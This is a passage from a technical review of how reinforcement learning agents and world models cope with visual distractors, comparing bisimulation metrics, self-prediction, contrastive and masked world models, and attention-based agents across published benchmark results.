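DBC-normed limits the length of each state's vector, and SimSR scales every vector to length 1. MICo reduces computation by comparing randomly sampled next states instead of using the pairing step, but a state with uncertain outcomes can then have a non-zero distance from itself. SimSR also compares samples, which it draws from a learned model. RAP corrects the reward difference for randomness in the policy's actions.

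The study covers 370 combinations of task and noise. On 20 tasks, the agent receives a list of numbers describing the body, plus 2 to 128 random noise values. In a harder version of six of these tasks, a fixed matrix mixes the noise with the useful numbers. On 14 other task set-ups, the agent receives images with a clean background, a still picture, a video or random pixel noise. The pictures and videos show driving cars, in grey or colour.

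The body always appears in front of the background, so these distractors never cover it. They fill 93% to nearly 100% of the image, depending on the task. Averaging the published returns over the 14 image tasks gives the following scores after about two million steps, with the same kind of background in training and testing:

| Method | Clean | Grey video | Colour video | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
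| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

Grey video backgrounds, the usual test for these methods, barely lowered plain SAC's average score. The drop was much smaller than in the Distracting Control Suite, but here the camera and the body's colours stay the same, and each training environment uses only four or five videos. Pixel noise was the hardest background for most methods.

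Some losses were much larger than the averages. On the cheetah task, SAC's score fell from 577 in clean scenes to 348 with colour videos, and SimSR's fell from 674 to 320. On a task in which the agent steers a small ball to a target, SAC's score rose from 327 to 888. The clean score varied enormously between its five runs, so the videos probably didn't cause the improvement. Excluding this task raises SAC's average loss with colour videos from 4% to 11%.

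RAP has the best average in three of the four columns, but this is poor evidence that metric learning helps. Luo and colleagues note that RAP's published settings almost switch off metric learning. Those settings also give reward prediction and self-prediction a ten-thousandth of the weight they have in the other methods. RAP uses a longer vector and lower learning rates, and either could have helped. Much of its lead comes from the reacher task, where it scored at least 930 with every background and no other method exceeded 681.

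MICo is better evidence that metrics help, since it only adds a metric to SAC and scored 50 points higher than SAC with colour videos. But DBC, which also uses a metric, came last in every column, so results with a metric evidently depend on the rest of the method.

Agents trained with every method struggled when tested with new still pictures as backgrounds. Each training run had used a single picture, so the agents had no variety to learn from. They had less trouble with new videos, especially grey ones, and SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive.

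### Separating the metric from normalisation and self-prediction

SimSR was clearly the best method when the observations were lists of numbers with added noise. It combines a metric with self-prediction and normalisation, so its high scores alone don't show which part matters. Luo and colleagues therefore added layer normalisation to every method. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each vector to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. The table shows average returns on six tasks with 32 strong noise inputs.

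| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

Adding normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's average, which then matched SimSR's even though DeepMDP uses no metric. SimSR gained nothing, probably because it already normalises its vectors. Removing self-prediction from a simplified SimSR sharply reduced its performance. Normalisation and self-prediction together can therefore account for SimSR's advantage on these tasks. Normalisation also matters for images, where removing it substantially lowered every method's returns.

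Returns still mix the quality of the encoder with everything else the agent does, so the team also measured the encoder directly. Let $\text{Pos}$ be the average distance between the vectors of two observations with the same task state but different noise. Let $\text{Neg}$ be the average distance between the vectors of two observations drawn at random. The denoising factor is

$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}.$$

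A perfect encoder has a $\text{Pos}$ of 0 and a factor of 1. If changing only the noise moves the vector by 1 on average, and random pairs are 3 apart, the factor is $(3 - 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5$. The factor resembles selectivity, but it measures changes in the encoder's vector rather than in the action.

The policy also affects this score, because an agent that keeps returning to similar states makes the comparison easier. To remove this effect, the experimenters let a SAC agent collect all the data and trained a separate encoder on them. This encoder did not influence the agent's behaviour, and they could train it on one objective at a time.

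Metrics alone removed some noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Layer normalisation widened the gap because it helped self-prediction a great deal and the metrics only modestly. Adding a metric to self-prediction generally did not improve the results. These findings are the strongest evidence against the metrics, but the main test used lists of numbers, and separating a body from a background video may be a different problem.

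Self-prediction without reward prediction worked in Luo and colleagues' experiments but led to collapse in those of Tomar and colleagues, possibly because Luo and colleagues compute the target vector with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, a common safeguard against collapse. The inputs also differed, and neither study tests which difference matters.

The extra objectives also make each update slower. On images, an update took 1.44 times as long with DeepMDP as with SAC, 2.03 times with DBC and 2.20 times with RAP. For a new agent, reward prediction and self-prediction with layer normalisation are the better starting point, and a metric is worth adding only if it improves on them.

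### Learning from recorded data

An agent can also learn from recordings without acting during training. *DMC-VB* provides a million recorded steps for each combination of task, distraction and skill level. The recordings come from policies ranging from random to expert. The tasks include controlling a walker, a cheetah and a humanoid, and steering a four-legged ant through mazes.

For the three walking and running tasks, the background is a still image or video of falling computer-generated objects. These backgrounds are closer to the cube in the example than driving videos are, but the recordings also vary the body's colour and the camera's position, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the objects. In the mazes, the distractors are new textures and colours on the walls and floor.

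The researchers trained each encoder on one objective, then froze it and trained a policy on the vectors it produced. The objectives were predicting actions, predicting the next vector and reproducing the image. The researchers also tried DINO, an encoder already trained on other images. Most of the policies learned by behavioural cloning, in which the network imitates the recorded actions. The comparison also included TD3-BC, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning from the recorded rewards.

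None of the pretrained encoders helped when expert data were plentiful. Training the encoder and policy together by plain behavioural cloning worked best overall. But policies that received the body's true joint angles and speeds did much better than those that learned from images, so plain cloning did not solve the distraction problem.

This result is consistent with the success of self-prediction in reinforcement learning, because here the encoder learned to predict the next vector without any reward, and training the policy could not correct it afterwards. Behavioural cloning also trains the encoder on the right action for every image, a far more direct signal than a reward.

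Pretraining an encoder on many recordings of mixed quality did improve a policy that had only a few expert examples to copy. In the mazes, pretraining on recordings of the ant heading for random, invisible goals also helped the ant learn a new task from a few examples.

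## World models that predict the whole image or only part of it

An agent with a world model can respond only to what the model stores about a scene, so the model's training objective strongly affects which objects distract the agent. Dreamer, the best-known design, learns by reproducing the whole camera image, including the background. In newer designs, the part of the model that makes predictions has to reproduce only some of the image, or none of it.

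### Why a busy background takes up capacity

Dreamer keeps a memory $h_t$, which it updates from its previous state and action, and a vector $z_t$ that describes the current image. The encoder computes this vector from the memory and the image. A second network, the prior, has to guess it from the memory alone. Leaving out a minor term, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\big].$$

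The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed image $o_t$, and the second penalises errors in the predicted reward $r_t$. The third is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ is from the prior's prediction. It grows when the vector contains information that the memory could not predict. Imagined sequences contain no images, so the model uses the prior's predictions.

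The image term adds up the errors of all the pixels. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, a relevant area covering 5% contains about 205 of the 4,096 pixels. If the average error per pixel is the same everywhere, the background accounts for 95% of the image loss. Halving the background's error then lowers the loss by 47.5%, while reproducing the relevant area perfectly lowers it by only 5%. The two areas would contribute equally only if the average error per pixel were 19 times as large in the relevant area.

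This imbalance does little harm in a clean scene, where the background never changes. The decoder, the network that draws the image, can store the background in its weights, so almost all the remaining error comes from the body. A background video changes with every frame, so the error stays high unless the vector describes the video.

To test what a model stores, *StarWM* uses a scene with a coloured shape in front of a random video frame. The agent's four actions change the shape's colour or its size and form. The shape's position and the background change at random at every step, so storing them does not help the model predict the future. *StarWM* then trains small networks, called probes, to read each property from the model's internal state.

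DreamerV3, the 2023 version of Dreamer, stored the shape's position almost exactly. The probes identified its form (circle, triangle, square or pentagon) 69% of the time just after encoding but only 29% of the time after 15 imagined steps, compared with 25% for guessing. The model preserved colour almost perfectly. In a variant with 20 possible backgrounds, a probe identified the current one 82% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

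An agent can sometimes perform well even when its world model stores the background. In Realistic ManiSkill, a simulated robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of one of 88 indoor scenes, which stay still during an episode. Freed and colleagues encoded many images with a 10.5-million-parameter version of DreamerV3 and, for each image's vector, found the five most similar vectors from other episodes. About 41% of these came from the same indoor scene, compared with about 1% expected from an encoder that ignored the scene. This version still had a return of 607 on the cube task and 851 on the tap task, while a version with 0.7 million parameters reached 435 and 105. The larger network apparently had enough capacity to represent both the scene and the task, although it might do even better on a plain background, which the experiment did not include.

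### Recognising future frames instead of drawing them

Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, removes the decoder. The derivation starts from Dreamer's image term and subtracts $\ln p(o_t)$, which does not depend on the model's state vector $s_t$:

$$I(o_t; s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o_t \mid s_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o_t)\big].$$

Contrastive learning can increase the mutual information between an image and its vector without reconstructing the image. Li's model is trained to use the current vector and the next few actions to pick out which frame in the training batch actually came next. It repeats this for every patch of the encoded frame, so all regions of the image count towards the match.

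Li compared this contrastive model with an early version of Dreamer and with a momentum model, which predicts the encoding of a later frame directly. Each agent trained for a million steps on three control tasks, with three runs per task. In clean scenes, all three ended up about equal. With coloured balls bouncing around the background, the contrastive model matched or beat Dreamer on two tasks, with its clearest lead on the cheetah task, while the momentum model barely learned anything. With colour videos, the contrastive model did far better than both on every task.

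The momentum model's failure is surprising because its objective resembles the self-prediction that worked well for agents without a world model. Li suggests that the model met its objective by storing the distractors' movement. But the contrastive model also receives the actions leading up to the later frame and compares individual patches. The momentum model does neither, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

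### Inverse dynamics as a filter

Another remedy keeps reconstruction but limits what the world model has to reconstruct. The model must then find the relevant regions without labels, and one way to do this is inverse dynamics, which means predicting the action from the images before and after it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \lVert \phi(e_t, e_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2.$$

Here $e_t$ and $e_{t+1}$ are features of two consecutive images, $a_t$ is the action between them, and $\phi$ is a small network. Like InfoPower's training objective, this loss favours whatever responds to the agent. InfoPower uses this to shape its vector, while newer methods use it to select parts of the image.

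StarWM divides the encoder's output into an 8-by-8 grid and learns four attention maps over it, which typically cover parts of the body. It trains these maps with inverse dynamics and a contrastive loss that favours content that stays similar from one frame to the next. Only the attended features enter the world model. A separate stream represents the rest of the image, and the decoder combines the two to reconstruct the full image, so the world model doesn't need to carry the background. The agent drops the second stream when it imagines.

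Reconstruction errors cannot change the attention maps, and the method depends on this restriction. When the researchers let all the losses train the maps, attention spread almost evenly over the image, and the return on a walking task with random background frames fell from 873 to 181. Training the maps only on the world model's own losses, without inverse dynamics or the contrastive loss, gave a return of 135.

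The returns below are averages of the scores in *StarWM* over six control tasks, with three runs per task. The agents trained for 3 million steps when the videos played in order and for 1 million steps in the other settings.

| Agent | Clean | Video in order | Random frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 165 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | – | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 794 | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM with reward prediction | – | 538 | 542 |

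R2-Dreamer has no decoder and instead learns features that don't duplicate one another. It did best when the background videos played in order but fell below DreamerV3 when the frames were random, so testing only one type of background would have given a misleading ranking. In clean scenes, StarWM's average is only 4% below DreamerV3's, but the gap is larger on the cheetah task, where StarWM scored 763 and DreamerV3 scored 895.

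*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters the image before it reaches the encoder. A small network uses the model's previous state to predict an 8 by 8 mask, and the agent multiplies the new image by this mask. The encoder receives only the masked image, and the decoder has to reproduce only that. A penalty limits how much of the image the mask lets through, but on its own it would favour a mask that hides everything. Inverse dynamics prevents this because the model has to infer the action, and a blank image contains no information about it.

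Because the mask depends on the previous state, a bright object that suddenly appears cannot attract attention because of how it looks, but the agent might also miss a relevant one. The experiments compare TaskSense with DreamerV3 over five runs of 500,000 steps, in clean scenes and with a random background frame at every step. They do not test objects that suddenly appear in the scene.

| Task | TaskSense, clean | DreamerV3, clean | TaskSense, distracted | DreamerV3, distracted |
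|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah, run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Hopper, hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| Walker, stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker, walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker, run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Average | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

TaskSense scores 69 points lower than DreamerV3 in clean scenes and 93 points higher under distraction. It matches DreamerV3 on only three of the six clean tasks, although Islam and Huber describe its clean performance as matching. The walker's running task accounts for 60% of the total shortfall in clean scenes. Strangely, TaskSense did better on that task with distractions than without, so unstable training may explain some of the shortfall. Nearly all the gain under distraction comes from the cheetah task and the two tasks in which the walker moves, and neither agent learned the cart-pole or hopper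 task.

During training, TaskSense samples its masks at random around the predicted values. Removing this randomness or the inverse dynamics greatly reduced returns on the two tasks tested. Making the decoder reconstruct the full image again reduced returns less. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from filtering the input and training on varied partial views, not from reconstructing less of the image.

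Islam and Huber expected random frames to be harder than a video in order. In the averages from *StarWM*, however, DreamerV3 did worse with videos in order, even though it trained three times as long on them. The KL term may explain this, because it adds little to the loss when the model stores a predictable video but more when it stores random frames, which are hard to predict.

### Adding moving rectangles until models collapse

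Removing reconstruction does not by itself prevent distraction. *CF-JEPA* tests joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), world models that predict only their own vector encoding of the next image. They learn from recordings without rewards. At test time, they receive an image of the goal and search for actions whose predicted outcome has a vector close to the goal's. Distractors can corrupt these models in the same way as the world models of reward-trained agents.

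The simplest model, LeWM, combines next-vector prediction with a regulariser that spreads the vectors out, so that the encoder cannot give every image the same one. SMWM replaces the regulariser with inverse dynamics. CF-JEPA uses both, and also splits its vector into a controllable part $z^c$ with 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part $z^u$ with 64:

$$\hat{z}^c_{t+1} = g(z^c_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{z}^u_{t+1} = h(z^u_t).$$

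Only the first prediction uses the action. An inverse-dynamics loss trains $z^c$ to encode information about the action, while an adversarial loss removes that information from $z^u$. The planner compares only the controllable parts.

The distractors are coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of a 224-by-224 image at constant speed. Each reaches 49 pixels into the image and is 18 to 36 pixels wide, so two of them cover about 5% of it. Because they are painted over the margins, they resemble foreground objects that cover nothing relevant. The models ran with the same number of rectangles as in training, so the results show how distractors impair learning. The scores of LeWM and SMWM without rectangles come from earlier publications.

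| Task | Rectangles | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0 | 86% | 66% | 61% |
| | 2 | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Block pushing | 0 | 96% | 83% | 78% |
| | 2 | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| | 64 | – | 27% | 57% |
| Two-room navigation | 0 | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| | 2 | 33% | 98% | 95% |
| | 32 | – | 46% | 82% |
| Cube moving | 0 | 74% | 84% | 81% |
| | 2 | 42% | 84% | 85% |
| | 128 | – | 73% | 70% |

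LeWM probably fails because the two rectangles are so easy to predict that a vector describing them satisfies the objective without describing the arm. Pixel area cannot explain the failure, because the rectangles are small and LeWM does not reconstruct images. The researchers trained a separate decoder to draw pictures from the reacher models' vectors. The arm was missing from the LeWM and SMWM pictures but clearly visible in those from CF-JEPA's controllable part.

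They also measured how many dimensions the vectors really use, with the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the vectors along one of their principal directions. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10, and a single non-zero variance gives 1. On the reacher task, adding two rectangles lowered the ratio from 48 to 2.2 for LeWM, from 3.7 to 1.0 for SMWM and from 42 to 13 for CF-JEPA.

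As the number of rectangles grew, SMWM's results began to vary widely between runs. With 16 rectangles on the pushing task, its success rate averaged 36% with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs collapsed and others only got somewhat worse. CF-JEPA's results worsened gradually, and none of its runs collapsed.

The cube task, whose results seem to contradict this pattern, is a poor test of distraction. The planner commands the gripper's position directly, so it needs only the goal image. Success did not change when the experimenters hid the whole scene or moved the camera so that the robot was out of view. They therefore added a reaching task in which the model has to infer the arm's joint angles from the image. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of 6 centimetres, CF-JEPA succeeded in 83% of trials and SMWM in 79%. With a tolerance of 2 centimetres, the rates were 35% and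 22%, though CF-JEPA's rate varied by 12 points between runs.

Splitting the vector can also hurt performance. On the pushing task, CF-JEPA did worse in clean scenes than in scenes with two rectangles. *CF-JEPA* suggests that the regulariser forces both parts of the vector to hold information, and since a clean scene has nothing uncontrollable, some information about the block ends up in the part that the planner ignores. Probes support this explanation, since they recovered the block's position and angle from the controllable part more accurately after training with rectangles. The model trained with rectangles also succeeded in 87% of trials when they were removed.

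### Goals that the agent does not control

CF-JEPA's planner receives its goal as a separate image, but many agents have to find the goal in the scene. In the reacher task for reward-trained agents, the target is placed at random and stays there throughout the episode, and the arm cannot move it. The target's position contains no information about the agent's actions, so inverse dynamics does not train the model to keep it. Islam and Huber acknowledge that treating what the agent controls as what matters has this limitation.

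StarWM scored 690 on the reacher task when the background showed random frames, but only 391 when it showed videos played in order. Its contrastive loss favours features that stay similar within an episode and differ between episodes. The target fits this description better than random frames do, but a video played in order fits it as well as the target does, and the attention maps then highlight the video instead. Also training the maps to predict the reward raised the score with ordered videos from 391 to 789.

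The ball in the ball-in-cup task moves only because the cup moves, so neither of StarWM's usual losses reliably preserves information about it. StarWM scored 98 with random frames and 114 with videos in order, and adding reward prediction raised these scores to 303 and 304. Most of the drop from its clean-scene score of 948 remains, although *StarWM* counts the improvement as a recovery. The 8-by-8 grid can also be too coarse for small objects, which may add to the problem.

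VIBES, the world model by Freed and colleagues, has no preference for things the agent controls. It replaces reconstruction with an objective that the model maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \ln \frac{p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{p_{\text{adv}}(s_t \mid \text{history})} + \ln p(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The numerator is the model's prediction of the next vector from the current vector and action. The denominator is the prediction of another network, the adversary, which receives all past images, vectors and actions. If the current vector contains a ball's position but not its speed, the adversary can infer the speed from earlier images and predict the next position better, so the ratio falls. This trains the encoder to store the speed. The last term trains it to store whatever the reward depends on, including a target that the arm cannot move.

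A vector that stored every distractor could also satisfy this objective. The vector's limited capacity pushes the encoder to discard them. The vector has only 50 numbers, its mean has a fixed length, and the encoder adds a fixed amount of noise. Freed and colleagues prove that the objective measures how much relevant information the vector lacks, but their theory doesn't cover the effect of limited capacity. In the ideal case, the encoder groups situations that have the same rewards and equivalent futures. This grouping is a bisimulation relation, and learning it directly avoids estimating the distances that a bisimulation metric needs.

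The team tested VIBES on the easy level of the Distracting Control Suite, with moving backgrounds, moving cameras and changing colours at the same time. The agents had not seen the test videos before, and each had five runs of 500,000 steps.

| Agent | Reacher | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 332 | 277 |
| VIBES, with reconstruction instead of the adversary | 360 | 417 |
| VIBES, without the adversary | 925 | 606 |
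| VIBES | 930 | 701 |

Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods fail on the reacher task because they focus on what the agent controls, while VIBES keeps the target because it affects the reward. This explanation doesn't fit the reconstruction variant well. That variant averaged only 360 points, with a wide 95% interval of ±280, even though it also predicts the reward and reconstruction doesn't favor what the agent controls. A more natural explanation for its result is that the target takes up few pixels, although the experiment doesn't test this.

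Removing the adversary made almost no difference on the reacher task. Without it, the method is close to the combination of reward prediction and self-prediction that worked well in agents without a world model. Reconstruction does not always hurt performance. On the walker task, it scored 639, slightly better than the full method's 574.

On Realistic ManiSkill, only 8% of VIBES's most similar vectors came from the same indoor scene on the cube task and 6% on the tap task, compared with 41% for DreamerV3. VIBES had returns of 562 and 757 on these tasks, not significantly different from those of the larger DreamerV3, which had three times as many parameters and trained on twice as many interactions. However, VIBES learns what matters for one reward, so it may have to learn its representation again if the task changes from touching the ball to touching the cube.

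### A background that follows the agent's actions

Inverse dynamics can also keep irrelevant things that respond to the agent. A dancer's shadow, for example, moves with the dancer but doesn't affect the dance. *Policy-shaped prediction* tests this case with the Reafferent environment, named after the biological term for sensations that an animal's own movements cause. The background behind the body is one of 2,500 pictures, each a 16-by-16 grid of randomly coloured squares. The picture depends on the time elapsed, which has 625 possible values, and the first component of the previous action, rounded to one of four values.

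A world model receives the action and can keep track of time, so it can learn to predict every picture perfectly. Storing the background then greatly reduces the image loss and adds almost nothing to the KL term. Methods that treat something as a distractor only if the agent does not affect it will miss this background. An inverse-dynamics objective would even encourage the model to keep it, because the picture reveals part of the action. The filters in StarWM, TaskSense and CF-JEPA would probably have this weakness, though the experiments described above used only distractors that do not respond to the agent.

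The table shows average returns on the cheetah task over three runs. DrQv2 has no world model and trains on randomly shifted images. DreamerPro is a version of Dreamer without reconstruction. TIA and Denoised MDP are the earlier methods that divide the scene into relevant and irrelevant parts.

| Agent | Clean | Driving-car video | Reafferent background |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQv2 | 736 | 364 | 565 |
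| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 |
| TIA | 774 | 549 | 200 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 |
| Policy-shaped prediction | 712 | 409 | 383 |

Every world model did worse with the predictable background than with the video, while DrQv2 did better. DrQv2 trains its encoder only to help estimate returns, so the encoder does not benefit from representing a background just because it is predictable. DreamerPro's low score again shows that removing reconstruction is not enough to prevent distraction.

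Policy-shaped prediction keeps DreamerV3's reconstruction but gives more weight to pixels that affect the policy. It adds up the components of the policy's action to get a single number $a$, then calculates how strongly $a$ depends on each pixel. These values are noisy, so a pretrained segmentation model divides the image into objects, and every pixel in an object gets the object's average:

$$W_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{j \in S_i} \left| \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j} \right|.$$

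Here $S_i$ is the set of pixels in the same object as pixel $i$, and $x_j$ is the value of pixel $j$. The method scales the weights to average 1, then mixes 90% of each weight with 10% of a uniform weight. In the earlier image, the body covers 5% of the pixels. If the policy depends 19 times as strongly on a body pixel as on a background pixel, and every pixel has the same error, the body's share of the image loss rises from 5% to 45.5%.

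The uniform part matters most early in training, when the policy is still poor and its preferences are almost random. Without it, the agent can get stuck with a bad policy and a bad model, because each depends on the other.

The method also adds a small network that predicts the previous action from the current image's encoding, and trains the encoder to make this prediction fail. The world model already receives the action directly, so the encoding doesn't need to include it. Inverse dynamics has the opposite goal, training the encoder to make the action predictable, and it uses two images instead of one. A single image of the cheetah reveals little about its last action, but the coloured grid can reveal part of it immediately.

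In tests that removed parts of the method, this adversarial network accounted for most of the improvement. Adding only this network to DreamerV3 raised the Reafferent return from 158 to 324, and the full method reached 383. Weighting pixels by the policy, without the segmentation model or the adversarial network, gave a Reafferent return of 379 but lowered the clean return to 418. Combining segmentation with policy weights, without the adversarial network, gave a Reafferent return of 231 and a clean return of 654. Only the full method did well in both settings, although with three runs each, the smaller differences are uncertain.

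Policy-shaped prediction was less successful on a harder task, in which a one-legged hopper has to stand. With the Reafferent background, only one of its three runs learned to stand, compared with none of the 12 runs of the other world models. With grey driving videos behind the hopper, replacing a small segmentation model with a larger version, which was better at separating the platform from the background, raised the return from 187 to 465. The hopper cannot move the platform, but it needs to know where the platform is to push off from it.

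## Agents that use only selected parts of the image

A policy cannot respond to pixels it does not receive. StarWM and TaskSense apply this idea to the input of a world model, and VAI uses it to extract a moving foreground. AttentionAgent, MaDi and OCCAM filter the input of a policy that has no world model. AttentionAgent passes on only ten positions, MaDi darkens pixels by varying amounts, and OCCAM blacks out everything outside a set of boxes.

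### How AttentionAgent chooses ten patches

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built AttentionAgent to act on a very small part of each image. The agent shrinks the image to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a 7-by-7 window across it in steps of four pixels. This gives 23 rows of 23 overlapping patches, or 529 patches, and each patch $x_i$ is a list of 147 numbers.

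Two small learned matrices turn every patch into a key $k_i$ and a query $q_i$, with four numbers each. The agent then compares every key with every query:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q_j / \sqrt{147})}{\sum_l \exp(k_i \cdot q_l / \sqrt{147})}, \qquad v_j = \sum_i A_{ij}.$$

Tang and colleagues describe this as a vote. Each row of $A$ adds up to 1, so each patch divides one vote among all the patches, and $v_j$ is the total that patch $j$ receives. The agent selects the ten patches with the most votes, discards their contents, and passes only the row and column of each patch's centre to the controller, 20 numbers in total. The controller is a small network with memory, and it chooses the action.

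A patch's location does not affect the vote. Two patches with the same pixels have equal queries, so they receive the same total. An exact copy of a road edge therefore ranks as high as the real one, wherever it lies in the image.

The agent has 3,667 learned parameters, while a competing world-model agent has about 4.7 million. Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolution strategy because choosing the top ten parts of the image gives no useful gradient. The strategy tests 256 sets of parameters at a time and moves the search towards the better ones.

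### AttentionAgent in altered games

In CarRacing, the agent sees a car from above and earns points for each new piece of track it visits. In DoomTakeCover, it dodges fireballs in a room and earns a point for every step it survives. Tang and colleagues trained agents on the original games and tested them on altered versions, with 100 episodes per version.

The table compares AttentionAgent with three conventional agents. The world-model agent learns to reconstruct images before it learns to act. The GA agent has the same architecture, but a genetic algorithm trains all of it to raise the score. The PPO agent is a convolutional network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

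| Game and alteration | Where the alteration lies | AttentionAgent | World model | GA | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | – | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| New colours | Lane and grass | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
| Black bars | Left and right edges, over the scene | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| Red blob | Above and to the right of the car, over the scene | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | – | 1,125 | 959 | – | – |
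| Higher walls | Around the room | 934 | 243 | – | – |
| New texture | Floor | 1,120 | 218 | – | – |
| Blue sign with text | Top of the image, over the scene | 1,035 | 240 | – | – |

AttentionAgent lost at most about 5% of its score in CarRacing, while the world-model agent lost between 27% and 82%. In DoomTakeCover, higher walls lowered AttentionAgent's score by 191 points. Because scores vary widely between episodes, the standard error of this difference is about 81 points, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

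The red blob is the alteration most like a foreground object. It covers little of the lane and stays in the same place relative to the car. It lowered PPO's score by only 10 points and GA's by only 26, so this is not evidence that an agent needs an attention bottleneck to ignore such an object. The agents' scores differ much more with the bars and the new colours.

Other changes to the image did distract AttentionAgent. When Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane beside the real one, with a different amount of blue, the agent selected patches on the fake lane, moved onto it and drove there. When they replaced the grass with a video of a cat, the agent selected the cat instead of the road and stopped.

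Replacing the grass with random noise lowered the score to −58. Each step costs 0.1 points and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the car covered very little of the track. An agent trained with the noise from the start averaged 577, although the ten patches it selected were always on the noise. *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tang and Ha, 2020) suggests that the agent inferred the lane's position from how many selected patches lay on each side of the screen. Selecting 20 patches instead of ten raised the average to 660, and selecting five lowered it to 452. Selecting fewer patches therefore did not force the agent to look at the road, and an agent can earn a fair score while selecting only distractors.

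*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) tried to make AttentionAgent cope better with new backgrounds. In its tests, AttentionAgent scored between −107 and −56 when any of four pictures replaced the grass. The new agent has an additional input layer that processes each patch together with the agent's previous action before the selection step. It scored 503 to 661 with three of the pictures but only 171 with the fourth. On the original track it scored 801, about 100 points lower than AttentionAgent.

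Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their main alterations suit attention-based methods. Apart from a mild change to the lane colour, they left the objects of interest unaltered. They concede that if those objects were altered, AttentionAgent might do as badly as agents without sparse attention, or worse. A fireball of a different colour would be a harder test, because the agent selects patches by their pixels, and a patch that no longer looks like fire may drop out of the top ten.

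### How MaDi learns a mask from reward

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, replace the fixed number of patches with a soft mask. A small convolutional network, the masker, looks at each video frame $o$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The agent multiplies the frame by this mask $M(o)$, and the encoder $f$ receives only the result:

$$z = f\big(o \odot M(o)\big).$$

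A value of 0 turns a pixel black, and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. The masker adds about 10,000 parameters to the agent, an increase of 0.2%.

The masker learns from the error in the agent's estimates of $Q$, without labels for which pixels matter and without a loss of its own. If the mask hides the pole that the agent must balance, the estimates get worse and training makes the pole visible again.

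Leaving irrelevant pixels visible does no harm in a scene that never changes, so training on that scene alone isn't enough for MaDi to learn to darken them. MaDi also trains on frames blended half and half with unrelated photographs, much as VIGOR does. The photographs change the background but not the correct value of $Q$, so darkening the background makes $Q$ easier to estimate.

Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that can take any value, with all others fixed, without changing the best policy or its $Q$-function. Taken literally, this definition includes most pixels of a ball, since recolouring one pixel does not hide the ball. The training procedure avoids this problem because each photograph changes the whole frame at once.

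### MaDi in simulation

All the agents in the next table trained for 500,000 steps in clean scenes, with five runs each. The tests are the easy and hard video versions of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, with and without the ground, and the Distracting Control Suite at a scale of 0.1. SVEA is MaDi without the masker. SGQN trains its encoder with help from a network that predicts which pixels most affect $Q$. This network adds about 25% to the parameter count.

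| Average return over six tasks | SAC | DrQ | SVEA | SGQN | MaDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 642 | 891 | 875 | 789 | 865 |
| Video, ground visible | 563 | 763 | 845 | 778 | 863 |
| Video, no ground | 175 | 179 | 481 | 626 | 664 |
| Distracting Control Suite | 195 | 297 | 363 | 473 | 459 |

MaDi kept almost all of its clean score when the ground was visible and about three quarters of it when the ground was removed. On the harder video test, it leads SGQN by only 38 points overall. SGQN scored higher on the finger task (554 to 358) and on walking (718 to 504), while MaDi scored higher on both cart-pole tasks.

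The masker helps far more when the agent also trains on the blended photographs. On the harder video test, adding it to plain SAC raised the average score by 8 points, from 175 to 183. Adding it to SVEA, which already trains on the photographs, raised the average by 183 points, from 481 to 664.

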